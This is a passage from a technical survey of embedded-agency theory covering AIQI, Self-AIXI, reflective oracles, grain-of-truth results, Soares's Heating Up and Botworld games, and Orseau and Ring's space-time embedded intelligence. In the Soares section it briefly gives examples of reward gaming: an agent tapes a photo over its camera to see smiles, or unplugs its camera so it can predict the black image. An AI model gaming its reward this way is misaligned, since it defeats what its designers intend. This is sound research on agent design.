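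AIQI still has the same problem with self-reference. The true distribution of returns depends on its policy, which depends on its predictors, and the proof requires those predictors to give the true distribution some weight. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition, then prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the best possible value in the true environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, AIQI achieves a tolerance of 0.1 if it acts at random in one cycle out of a thousand and records returns on a scale of 1,000 levels. AIXI has no such guarantee for tolerances below 1/4, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random.

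The guarantee covers only histories that AIQI produces itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour. In a version of their example, a job has ten steps. The easy method always gives a reward of 0.3, while the expert method gives 1 if the worker makes no mistakes and 0 otherwise. AIQI learns from records of a careless worker who completes the expert method without a mistake only 15% of the time. It learns that starting the expert method gives an average reward of 0.15, so it chooses the easy method, even though it could get 1 by taking the correct action at every step. AIXI would learn from the same records how each action affects the job, and would choose the expert method.

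Self-AIXI could make the same mistake, because it would treat the worker's actions as its own and predict that it will be careless too. Learning from the recorded actions kept it safe in the irradiated room because the radiation that caused the wrong actions would still be there on the next visit, but the careless worker will not be doing the job next time.

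## The case for a larger hypothesis class: reflective oracles

Self-AIXI and AIQI each need a hypothesis class that contains a description of their own behaviour, but adding this description to an existing class can change the behaviour it describes. Some theorists attribute this problem to the choice of class rather than to a limit on self-knowledge. They would solve it with a class that already contains every agent that reasons with it. The usual convergence theorem would then cover worlds containing such agents.

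Giving every hypothesis access to a halting oracle is not enough for the agent to model itself. The larger class contains near-optimal AIXI, which is limit-computable, but an agent that plans over this class is harder to compute than AIXI was. Describing that agent takes a stronger oracle, one that determines whether programs with a halting oracle ever halt. Each stronger oracle given to the hypotheses also increases the computing power the agent needs, much as raising AIXItl's time limit did.

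A reflective oracle avoids this ladder because it answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* gives the version described here.

### What the oracle answers

The programs can flip coins, so a program $T$ given an input $x$ outputs a symbol $a$ with some probability $\lambda_T(a \mid x)$. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because $T$ may run forever. A query to the oracle is the question of whether $T$, given $x$, outputs $a$ with probability greater than some fraction $p$. The oracle answers yes or no, sometimes at random.

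An oracle is reflective if, for every program $T$ and input $x$, there are numbers $q_a$, one for each symbol, that meet three conditions:

1. The numbers $q_a$ add up to 1.
2. Each $q_a$ is at least $\lambda_T(a \mid x)$, the probability that $T$ outputs $a$ when it uses this same oracle.
3. The oracle always answers yes if $p < q_a$ and always answers no if $p > q_a$. If $p$ equals $q_a$ exactly, it may answer at random, with any bias.

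If $T$ always finishes, the first two conditions imply that $q_a$ equals $\lambda_T(a \mid x)$, so the oracle's answers about $T$ are correct except possibly at the exact threshold. The definition is circular, since the programs' probabilities depend on the oracle and the oracle's answers depend on those probabilities, so the existence of such an oracle needs proof. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved it with a fixed-point argument.

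### The program that does the opposite

In the proof that no program predicts all others, program D waits for a prediction of its own output and then does the opposite. With a reflective oracle, D can reconstruct its own source code and query the oracle about whether D outputs "left" with probability greater than 1/2. D then outputs "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no.

Let $r$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. D then outputs "left" with probability $1-r$. Since D always finishes, $q_{\text{left}} = 1-r$. There are three cases:

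- If $q_{\text{left}}$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so D would never output "left" and $q_{\text{left}}$ would be 0.
- If $q_{\text{left}}$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, so D would always output "left" and $q_{\text{left}}$ would be 1.
- If $q_{\text{left}}$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. Answering yes half the time makes D output "left" half the time, which is consistent.

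The oracle can answer consistently only by flipping a fair coin. The earlier contradiction came from requiring a definite prediction of what D would do. The oracle only has to be right about D's probabilities, and D can't exploit the outcome of the flip before it happens.

The coin can be biased for other programs. If D asks the oracle whether D outputs "left" with probability greater than 0.7, then by the same reasoning the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time, so D outputs "left" 70% of the time.

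### Programs that never finish

Suppose a program outputs "left" with probability 0.5, outputs "right" with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle's probabilities must add up to 1, so the remaining 0.3 must be divided between "left" and "right". The definition allows any split, so $q_{\text{left}}$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

Another program can find $q_{\text{left}}$ by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval of about 0.001. This search never runs the original program, so it works even when that program is stuck.

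AIXI's class had to include environments that stop producing percepts, but a class built on a reflective oracle doesn't need to. One can list every program and use the oracle to complete each one into an environment that always produces another percept. This removes the missing probability that some theorists interpret as a chance of death. An agent with this class would have to represent its death as an endless run of percepts with no reward, which has the same value as the percepts stopping.

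### Why the best choice stays inside the class

Exact AIXI is hard to compute partly because calculation may never reveal whether two actions are tied. A reflective oracle resolves this problem with a single query.

Take an environment whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision with the oracle's help. The same program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, because rewards beyond a distant enough horizon barely matter. To compare two actions, the agent constructs a program $C$ that outputs "left" with probability

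$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 + V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right})\,\right]$$

and "right" otherwise. It then asks the oracle whether $C$ outputs "left" with probability greater than 1/2, and goes left if the answer is yes. If the values are 0.62 and 0.60, the probability is 0.51 and the answer is yes. If they differ only in the eleventh decimal place, the answer is still correct. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then a best one. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those with the third, and so on.

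So a program with a reflective oracle can follow an optimal policy for any environment of this kind. The policy stays in the class partly because it randomises when actions tie. A Bayesian agent also always has a deterministic optimal policy, such as one that goes left in every tie, but that policy may lie outside the class.

The agent's mixture must belong to the class too. This is easy to arrange if the prior weights add up to 1. Simplicity weights usually add up to less, and a program can only approximate them from below. The solution, shown here for a mixture $\zeta$ over policies $\pi$ with weights $\omega(\pi)$, is a program $Q$ that refers to its own completed probabilities. Write $\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})$ for the probability that $\pi$ takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$ when it receives the percepts $e_1$ to $e_{t-1}$. $Q$ outputs its next action with probability

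$$\lambda_Q(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})},$$

where $\zeta$ is $Q$ itself after the oracle has completed it. $Q$ obtains its own text by quining and finds the denominator by questioning the oracle, so it never has to run itself. Completion can only raise a program's probabilities. Multiplying both sides by the denominator therefore gives

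$$\zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t}) \;\ge\; \omega(\pi)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$$

for every policy $\pi$ in the class. This is the same kind of lower bound that made AIXI's predictions converge, and here the mixture that satisfies it belongs to the class.

### Reflective AIXI and its adversary

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's hypothesis class with the environments that programs with a reflective oracle can produce. A world containing another reflective AIXI that uses the same oracle has positive prior weight, so the first agent can learn to predict the second. Wyeth credits the construction to MIRI, where much of the criticism of AIXI began. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor extended reflective oracles to decisions over many steps in a second paper in 2015.

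Leike and Hutter's adversary, which rewards the agent only after mispredicting one of its actions, no longer causes a contradiction. The adversary can now use the oracle to draw its prediction from the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent knows this and has two actions, "left" and "right". If its policy favoured "left", the adversary would probably predict "left", so "right" would be worth more and the agent would always choose it. The policy therefore can't favour "left", and the same argument rules out favouring "right". The agent chooses each action half the time, and the first misprediction comes after two cycles on average.

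The original existence proof gave no way to compute an oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. With this oracle, every policy in the class is limit-computable, including reflective AIXI's exact policy. Leike and Hutter had shown limit-computability only for near-optimal versions of ordinary AIXI.

However, reflective AIXI still receives its actions as inputs, so it assigns no probability to its own next action, even though it can model an identical agent in its environment. The larger class therefore resolves the computability argument, because it contains an exact description of such an agent, but it doesn't resolve the argument from form.

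### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had encountered the same circularity in 1993. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, form beliefs about each other's strategies and always play a best response to those beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior gives some weight to what the others will in fact do, the players learn to predict each other and end up playing almost as in a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. The phrase "grain of truth" comes from this work. The difficulty was finding a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

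Small classes are easy to find. One example, for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until anyone has defected, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. If a player is nearly certain that the other will start defecting in round 50, the best response may be to start in round 49, which is also a strategy in the class. But this class covers only one game, whose rules the players already know.

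John Nachbar later proved that, in a wide range of repeated games, no class of strategies can have all of the following properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes, such as renaming the actions, never lead out of the class.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.

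The class based on reflective oracles has the first three properties but not the last. It contains a strategy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle for the action that the $t$-th program on a list is more likely to take, then takes the other action. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one takes, in some round, an action to which this strategy gives zero probability.

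Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If we add a small random real number to every payoff, exact ties almost never happen, so rational players don't randomise. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they have learned.

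*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* replies that payoffs with arbitrary real numbers lie outside the theory, which covers only a countable class. Within that class, the oracle can split the missing probability of unfinished programs so that the two payoffs are exactly equal. The reply is valid, but it makes the result depend on exact ties, and real-world payoffs are rarely free of noise.

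The same paper proves two convergence results. The first is that Bayesian players with this class in a known repeated game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies. The 2016 paper had not fully proved this because it focused on agents that don't know the game. The second result covers those agents and uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. This makes the agent explore more than an ordinary Bayesian agent would. In any computable game, the probability that limit-computable agents of this kind play nearly best responses approaches 1. They don't need to know at the start how many other players there are, or even that there are any.

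### Self-AIXI in its own class

Reflective oracles also provide a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's own policy, which Catt and colleagues' proof assumed. A program with the oracle can use both of Self-AIXI's mixtures to calculate the value of each action to any precision. It can then use the question about $C$ to choose between actions. The resulting policy is a program with a reflective oracle, so it is in the policy class.

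This theorem has two versions. In the first, only the policies use the oracle, and an ordinary program must be able to calculate the environment mixture. This limits the version's usefulness, because no program can list all such environments, so there is no obvious way to build a mixture over all of them. In the second version, environments and policies share one oracle, which completes percepts and actions separately.

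Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions on-policy with either version, but neither establishes Catt and colleagues' other assumption, that the agent is sensible off-policy.

### One mixture or two

Some sequences of actions defeat joint AIXI's mixture. Wyeth repairs this by letting the programs in the mixture consult a reflective oracle. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI. Writing $\rho$ for the joint mixture, the agent chooses

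$$\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h_{<t}\,a\,\right].$$

Unlike joint AIXI, it plans only one step ahead and expects to act as $\rho$ predicts after that. A program with the oracle can now compute the agent's own policy, so the ordinary convergence theorem covers the agent's predictions of both percepts and actions. Like Self-AIXI, it would learn to stay out of the irradiated room.

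Self-AIXI's separate prior weights for policies and environments seemed to keep it from ever connecting its actions with the machine in the room with the red and green light. Wyeth shows that, with reflective oracles, two separate mixtures differ less from a joint one than this suggests. His argument has two halves:

1. A program that takes its percepts from Self-AIXI's environment mixture $\xi$ and its actions from the policy mixture $\zeta$ generates whole histories. It is therefore one of the hypotheses in $\rho$, and $\rho$ never gives a history less than a fixed fraction of the probability that this program gives it.
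2. The percept forecasts of $\rho$ form an environment, and its action forecasts form a policy. Self-AIXI's classes contain both. The mixtures $\xi$ and $\zeta$ together therefore never give a history less than a fixed fraction of the probability that $\rho$ gives it.

If the environment in the second step takes 100 bits to describe and the policy takes 120, Self-AIXI's total surprisal exceeds that of self-reflective AIXI by at most about 220 bits over its lifetime. The second step fails for ordinary mixtures because a forecast from a joint mixture is a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approximate from below, and the ratio itself may not be approximable from below. With a reflective oracle, a program can calculate the ratio to any precision.

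In the room with the light, one of Self-AIXI's environment hypotheses now predicts whatever the joint mixture would predict. Under this hypothesis, the agent's actions are evidence about the machine, and the hypothesis gains weight if using that evidence improves its predictions of the percepts. Self-AIXI can therefore learn to forecast as though it were part of its environment, while Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions come from a separate source. Wyeth concludes that the two mixtures differ only in inductive bias, meaning what each agent finds plausible at the start.

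A fixed factor can matter a great deal early on, even though it matters little over an infinite history. With a factor of $2^{220}$, two agents can disagree completely about any particular decision. An agent with one chance to infer that it is the machine in the corner can't rely on later observations to correct its mixture.

### Agents that predict a whole universe

Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory of this kind of agent, in which the starting bias is central. Each hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$, which assigns a probability to every history of one agent's actions and percepts. The agent averages universes into a mixture $\rho$ and updates it after each of its own actions and after each percept. The mixture's forecast of the next action is the agent's self-model, and its forecast of the percept that follows is the agent's model of the environment.

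The effect of this on choice is clearest in universes without randomness, where the agent's next action is already fixed. Going left rules out every universe in which the agent goes right, so the agent compares the universes that would remain after each action and picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in.

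Their convergence theorem extends the result of Blackwell and Dubins to forecasts of actions as well as percepts. It requires a grain of truth, which is harder to guarantee than before because the true universe includes the agent. Changing the agent's prior or planning method changes how it acts, and so changes the universe that the prior has to cover.

These agents can plan in several ways. An embedded best response assumes the best action at every future step, without limit, so it ignores the self-model, as joint AIXI does. A $k$-step planner assumes the best action for $k$ steps and then relies on the self-model. Suppose that choosing a room and pressing a button take one cycle each. A one-step planner that knows the radiation's effects expects a reward of about 0.5 from the irradiated room and stays in the safe one. A two-step planner also plans the button press, so it assumes that the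 robot will press the right button, expects a reward of 1 and goes in. Both have the same self-model, but only the one-step planner uses it to predict the button press. The same applies to the technician who replaces the agent's program overnight. A universe can contain the replacement, but it affects the agent's decision only if the agent stops maximising and relies on its self-model before the replacement happens.

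### When one's own action is evidence about others

The main difference from Self-AIXI is that beliefs about the agent and beliefs about its environment can depend on each other. Meulemans and colleagues measure this dependence for a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Meulemans and colleagues call this the degree of functional similarity, $S$. Suppose two robots each follow either rule A or rule B. The first robot assigns a prior probability of 0.4 to both following A, 0.4 to both following B, and 0.1 to each of the mixed cases. Each robot follows each rule with probability 0.5, so if the choices were independent, each combination would have probability 0.25. A universe with matching rules therefore has $S = \log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68 bits. If the first robot does something that only rule A would produce,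 its probability that the other robot follows A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With separate priors, $S$ is always zero, and the robot would learn nothing about the other from its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this case their agents act exactly like the corresponding dualistic agents.

They also prove that a simplicity prior always includes some dependence. A universe with two copies of the same agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the shared program needs to appear only once. Taking this dependence into account never increases total prediction loss averaged over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, though it can increase the loss in a particular universe.

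The effect on behaviour is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior.

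With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that the other is a copy. A history of identical moves raises that confidence, because two independent policies would have agreed only by chance. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in all $k$ rounds so far. Cooperation is then better as soon as

$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

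Suppose that $\alpha = 0.3$ and that $m_k$ is 1, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.4 after zero, one, two and three rounds.

| Rounds of joint defection so far | Confidence that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.42 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.49 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.52 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round onwards. If $m_k$ never fell below 0.43, they would defect forever. The prior therefore determines which outcome occurs, even though the agents are perfect copies in both cases.

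Classical game theory doesn't allow cooperation here, because it assumes that the other player's move stays the same whatever the first player does. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a new solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent plays a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others', and those beliefs match what happens in play. They prove that in repeated games where everyone sees every move, agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. In more general environments they prove a weaker result, which allows each agent's private history to carry information about the others. In both cases, beliefs about actions that nobody takes can stay wrong.

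### A second kind of oracle

All of this assumes that the true universe, agent included, is in the class. Meulemans and colleagues require the class to contain every computable universe and every universe that combines their agents with a computable environment. They would also like it to contain as few other uncomputable universes as possible. They satisfy the requirements first with reflective oracles and then with an oracle of their own, the reflective universal inductor. Programs can query this second oracle only about the universal mixture, for example whether the mixture assigns a probability greater than $p$ to the next bit of a history being 1. The mixture is an average over those same programs, so the definition is circular again, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists.

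| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any single program | The forecast of the universal mixture |
| Missing probability of unfinished programs | Goes to arbitrary outputs | Stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Each agent may have its own | All agents share one |
| Queries for each action | No limit | A limit that the program computes beforehand |
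| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | A fixed number of steps |

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's method, because a program that gets stuck adds nothing to the forecast. It also resembles how engineers use a trained prediction model, which agents consult without inspecting the programs behind it. Its disadvantages are the shared prior and the limited planning. Meulemans and colleagues note that the arbitrary outputs a reflective oracle adds don't stop the mixture from converging when the true environment is computable, so these outputs are a smaller problem than they might seem.

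### Which oracle, and whose

There are many reflective oracles. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output "left" than "right", then outputs "left" if the answer is yes and "right" if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes every time, no every time, or yes half the time. Nothing about the program favours one of these answers, so it can always output "left" with one reflective oracle and always output "right" with another.

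Every environment that an ordinary program can compute is in the class whichever oracle one picks. The rest of the class varies widely with the oracle, because for any probability distribution there is some reflective oracle that makes it computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* leaves open whether anything besides the ordinary computable distributions is in the class for every oracle.

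With several agents, the oracle can also determine the outcome of a game. Suppose two agents know each other's policies and each gets a reward of 1 if they choose the same side of the road. The oracle's answers determine whether both go left, both go right, or both flip a coin. If the agents always choose the same side, their coordination comes from the oracle they share rather than from their own reasoning. Wyeth expects that a theory of cooperation between copies would need a specially chosen oracle.

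Sharing the oracle is therefore a strong assumption. Giving each agent its own oracle wouldn't avoid the assumption, since the separate oracles would have to give consistent answers about one another. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find the assumption hard to justify for players in general, though they suggest it might suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind.

The objection has less force against an agent that models only itself. Such an agent can reasonably use the same oracle for its beliefs about its own actions and about the world. The world doesn't have to use the oracle, and the convergence results should still hold if the world is an ordinary computable environment. This case matters most for the question of whether a universal learner can predict its own policy.

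The agent also remains computationally unbounded. A real machine can only compute provisional answers for a limit-computable oracle, and it can't tell when they are final. Before then, they may be inconsistent, and even the prediction for the program that does the opposite of what is predicted may be wrong. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, but he doesn't consider them realistic and expects the theory will eventually have to do without them.

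## The case that unbounded computation hides the problem

Every idealised agent described so far has unlimited time to think. A robot's computer, by contrast, is a small part of the world the robot is trying to predict, and thinking takes time and electricity. Several MIRI researchers conclude that the idealised agents leave out what makes self-knowledge hard. A learner that can simulate every possible world doesn't need a short, rough model of itself, so studying it may reveal little about how a finite machine could acquire one.

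### Two problems for an agent that its universe computes

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) examines how the problems that Solomonoff and Hutter solved change when the universe computes the agent.

Solomonoff's problem is to predict a sequence of bits. To state it, one has to decide which environments are possible, how to score a predictor in each, and how much weight each one gets. Solomonoff allows every program, with the simplicity weights that AIXI later took over. A predictor $A$ then has the total score

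$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A),$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the length of program $M$ and $S_M(A)$ adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that $A$ gave to the bits $M$ produced. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that always answers 1/2 scores −10 after ten bits, and a perfect one scores 0.

Soares argues that all three decisions have to be made again for a predictor inside the environment. Most programs don't contain the predictor, so it would be strange to test it against them. But restricting the test to programs that do requires a definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm, and nobody has a good one. Scoring is also harder, because the predictor can change what it has to predict. For example, it could unplug its own camera and then predict the black image perfectly. Finally, the weights should favour simple realities, but it is unclear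 which realities are possible. Soares doesn't want to assume that the possible realities are the set of all programs, since physics looked Newtonian for centuries and turned out not to be.

Solomonoff's method solves the original problem by being larger than the environment, since one of the programs it considers is the true one. Limiting the method's computing time doesn't make it fit inside the environment because, as with AIXItl, running all the programs takes longer than any one of them is allowed to run. A world that computes the predictor therefore exceeds the limit too, and Soares concludes that the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

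Only exact descriptions of the world get a probability of zero, so the predictor can still use an inexact one that predicts well. But a fast program that treats the predictor's computer as just a source of heat and noise leaves out the predictor's own reasoning. To include it, the predictor would need beliefs about the results of calculations it has no time to carry out. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might give a probability of 1/10 to its being a 7. In 2015, Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed.

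Hutter's problem adds actions and rewards. If the agent is part of the environment, someone has to specify which part it is and what would happen if that part did something else. Soares also objects to scoring an agent by what it observes. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces could tape a photograph in front of its camera. If its goal were instead to make diamond, its designers would have to find the carbon atoms in whatever model of physics it had learned. Finding the agent in such a model is a similar problem, because neither the agent nor the carbon is labeled.

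### Why heat is hard to represent

The box with ten prizes and a thermometer comes from Soares's Heating Up game. The agent gets a reward of 1 for taking one prize and 10 for cracking the box. Overheating gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Cracking the box means reversing a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but extremely hard to undo.

Suppose two robots have the same policy, but one looks up the answer in a table its designers stored in memory and stays cool, while the other calculates the answer and overheats. Both send the same command, but the first gets 10 and the second gets 0. An environment in Hutter's sense responds only to actions, so it can't treat the two robots differently. This is why Soares says that the Legg-Hutter score doesn't cover the game. A clever agent might be able to crack the box without overheating, perhaps by spreading the work over a week, but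 that depends on its hardware.

An earlier version of the game had two players, Rob and Omega. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can instead exploit Omega's cooperation, which gives Rob 3 and Omega 0, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats Rob up. If Omega detects this heat, it protects itself by defecting, and each gets 1. AIXItl tries about $2^l$ programs in every cycle, whichever action it chooses, so it always heats up and gets 1. A simple program that cooperates without a long calculation gets 2.

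Readers objected that people can't stop their brains from giving off heat either. One suggested that Rob could run hot in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that Omega could learn nothing from his temperature. That might work against an opponent that adapts, but not against one that always punishes heat.

Wyeth replies to the box version that an approximation of AIXI which controls its calculations would learn that they produce heat. This reply treats thinking as an action like any other. Suppose the agent can take one prize, think for a minute or think for an hour. After a few boxes, it will have seen that an hour of thinking is followed by heat and a destroyed prize. It can learn to avoid this without knowing that it is the thing getting hot.

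The reply assumes that choosing how long to think takes much less work than the thinking itself. If the agent took an hour to choose among the three options, it would overheat while choosing. The agent also needs earlier experience with similar boxes. Wyeth says the details depend on where one draws the boundary around the approximation, and he considers the game unfair to an agent that doesn't control its calculations.

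Exact AIXI can't serve as the chooser that uses little computation. Wyeth tried to design an AIXI that would send a few bits of advice to a slower reasoning program, but concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. An agent that could reverse the hash on its own would have no reason to manage a program that can't do so easily. For the same reason, AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper. Wyeth now largely agrees with the critics on this point. He no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation, though he thinks that studying approximations might help.

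### A robot that has to rewrite its own program

Soares made a sharper version of the criticism with Botworld, a simulated grid world. Each robot's computer is an object in that world, so other robots can read its program. In one game, Rob carries cargo worth \$1 and Omega carries cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade, but only if it can see from Rob's program that Rob is committed to the trade. Rob has five steps:

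1. Rob moves into Omega's cell.
2. Rob rewrites the first eight registers of its memory so that they plainly commit it to dropping its cargo and doing nothing else that turn. Omega reads them.
3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the \$100.
5. Rob returns home, where its cargo counts as reward.

A small program written for this game gets the \$100 every time. AIXItl never does, even if the game repeats for as long as one likes so that it can learn the rules. It can learn what Omega wants, but its actions go to a single output register, and none of them changes the registers that hold its own program. Its planning also assumes that it will keep choosing actions in the same way. Soares concludes that AIXItl is no longer the best agent of its size and speed once it is part of the world. (One reader pointed out that AIXItl's guarantee was narrower to begin with, since it covers only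 rivals whose good performance has a formal proof.)

Some readers instead blamed the component that any robot would need to translate AIXItl's output into movements. They argued that a bad translator would handicap any program. If it couldn't express "move right", for example, even a very intelligent program couldn't make the robot move right. They added that people can't rewrite their brains into a fixed list of commands either, so they would also fail Omega's test.

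Another reader proposed improving the wiring so that the robot would treat each output of AIXItl as a complete new program, save a backup of AIXItl, run the new program and then restore the backup. The new programs would be written in a language in which every program finishes, and they would have no access to the backup. AIXItl could then learn to send the program that Omega wants. The reader admitted that AIXItl still wouldn't understand that it could die, and that Omega could defeat the scheme by requiring the register with the backup to be empty.

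The most direct wiring would let AIXItl write to its own program registers. Soares replied that the agent would stop being AIXItl after its first change to them, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply. The changed agent might not even keep a model of its environment.

One objector in the discussion had argued that Solomonoff's method could learn everything relevant about the robot, and he tried to describe the necessary program. It would simulate the room, the camera and the robot's circuits, with a computable approximation in place of the processor. Then he noticed that this program, like all of AIXI's hypotheses, would still take AIXI's real action as an input and set the voltage on the simulated output wires to match. Nothing that happened inside the simulated processor would determine that voltage, even if a laser cut the processor in half. He conceded that he had found the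 boundary between agent and world that Soares was talking about.

Soares said he was claiming that building a general intelligence takes more than building better approximations of AIXI, not that Solomonoff's method couldn't learn such facts. The Botworld game supports his claim, but it tests what an agent can do more than what it can know. With the backup scheme, AIXItl could win the \$100 without discovering that the programs it sends temporarily replace it.

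### An agent that is only a pattern in the world

Soares and his colleagues looked for models with no boundary between agent and environment. The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed one in 2012 in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which removes the boundary in two stages. They first store the agent's program and memory in the environment, which can then change both. They then have the environment run the program too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides.

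After the second stage, nothing is left of the exchange of actions and percepts. Let $m_t$ be whatever occupies the agent's part of memory at step $t$. Let $\rho$ be a probability distribution that describes how the world develops, $u$ a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ the weight of step $t$. The value of a history is

$$V(m_{<t}) = \sum_{m_t}\rho(m_t \mid m_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(m_{1:t}) + V(m_{1:t})\bigr],$$

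and the best agent is the initial string $m_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value. The limit $l$ is the longest program that the programmers are willing to write. They make the only real choice, before the agent starts. Everything the agent does afterwards is part of how the world develops.

Orseau and Ring give an example set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a critical pattern, its "heart", and utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. Suppose the programmers think gliders will come from the left with probability 0.7 and from the right with probability 0.3. A pattern with a fixed shield on its left survives for 100 steps if they come from the left and 5 if they come from the right, or 71.5 on average. A pattern that detects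 the gliders' direction and then moves its shield survives for 80 steps in both cases. If every step counts equally, the pattern that moves its shield is the better agent.

Orseau and Ring point out that an agent inside the world changes the world by calculating, so predicting the effects of its actions involves predicting its own calculations. Their definition avoids this difficulty by ranking whole programs by their results. Whether the best program models itself depends on whether doing so is worth the time and memory. An agent defined this way can also anticipate that people will change its code, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI can't do even in principle.

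They also show that no agent can be best in every environment once its program is part of the world. For any agent, there is an environment that reads its code and gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to every other.

Critics mainly complain that the definition assumes too little. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that the programmers have to supply $\rho$, which must already contain their beliefs about the world, so the definition explains little about how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves write that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. The definition also implies that the best program would have the right amount of self-knowledge, but doesn't explain how it would get any. The designer needs unlimited computing time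 to search for that program, so the definition still assumes an unbounded reasoner, which is now the designer rather than the agent.

### Searching the world for one's own program

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel put more structure into the agent's beliefs with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory they published in 2021. Kosoy, a researcher then associated with MIRI, explains it in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

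She starts from a flaw in hypotheses that describe the world as the agent perceives it. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that the laws of physics have not changed. Another is that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. Physicists would reject the second immediately, because nothing in physics gives one camera a special role. But for an agent like AIXI, "all pixels are black" is a very simple condition, so the second hypothesis is only slightly longer than the first and gets nearly as much weight as hypotheses with other short additions.

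Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses instead describe the universe from no one's point of view. Each one covers both the physical world and the outputs of programs, and can connect the two. For example, it can include the claim that the number on a certain screen is the output of a certain program, even if the agent doesn't know the number.

The agent then has to find itself in this universe. It knows its own source code, which it can obtain by quining, and it searches for places where the universe runs that code. To test whether a universe runs a program, the agent supposes that the program has one output, then another, and compares the resulting physical worlds. If the worlds differ, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, there is no reason to think it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that it does.

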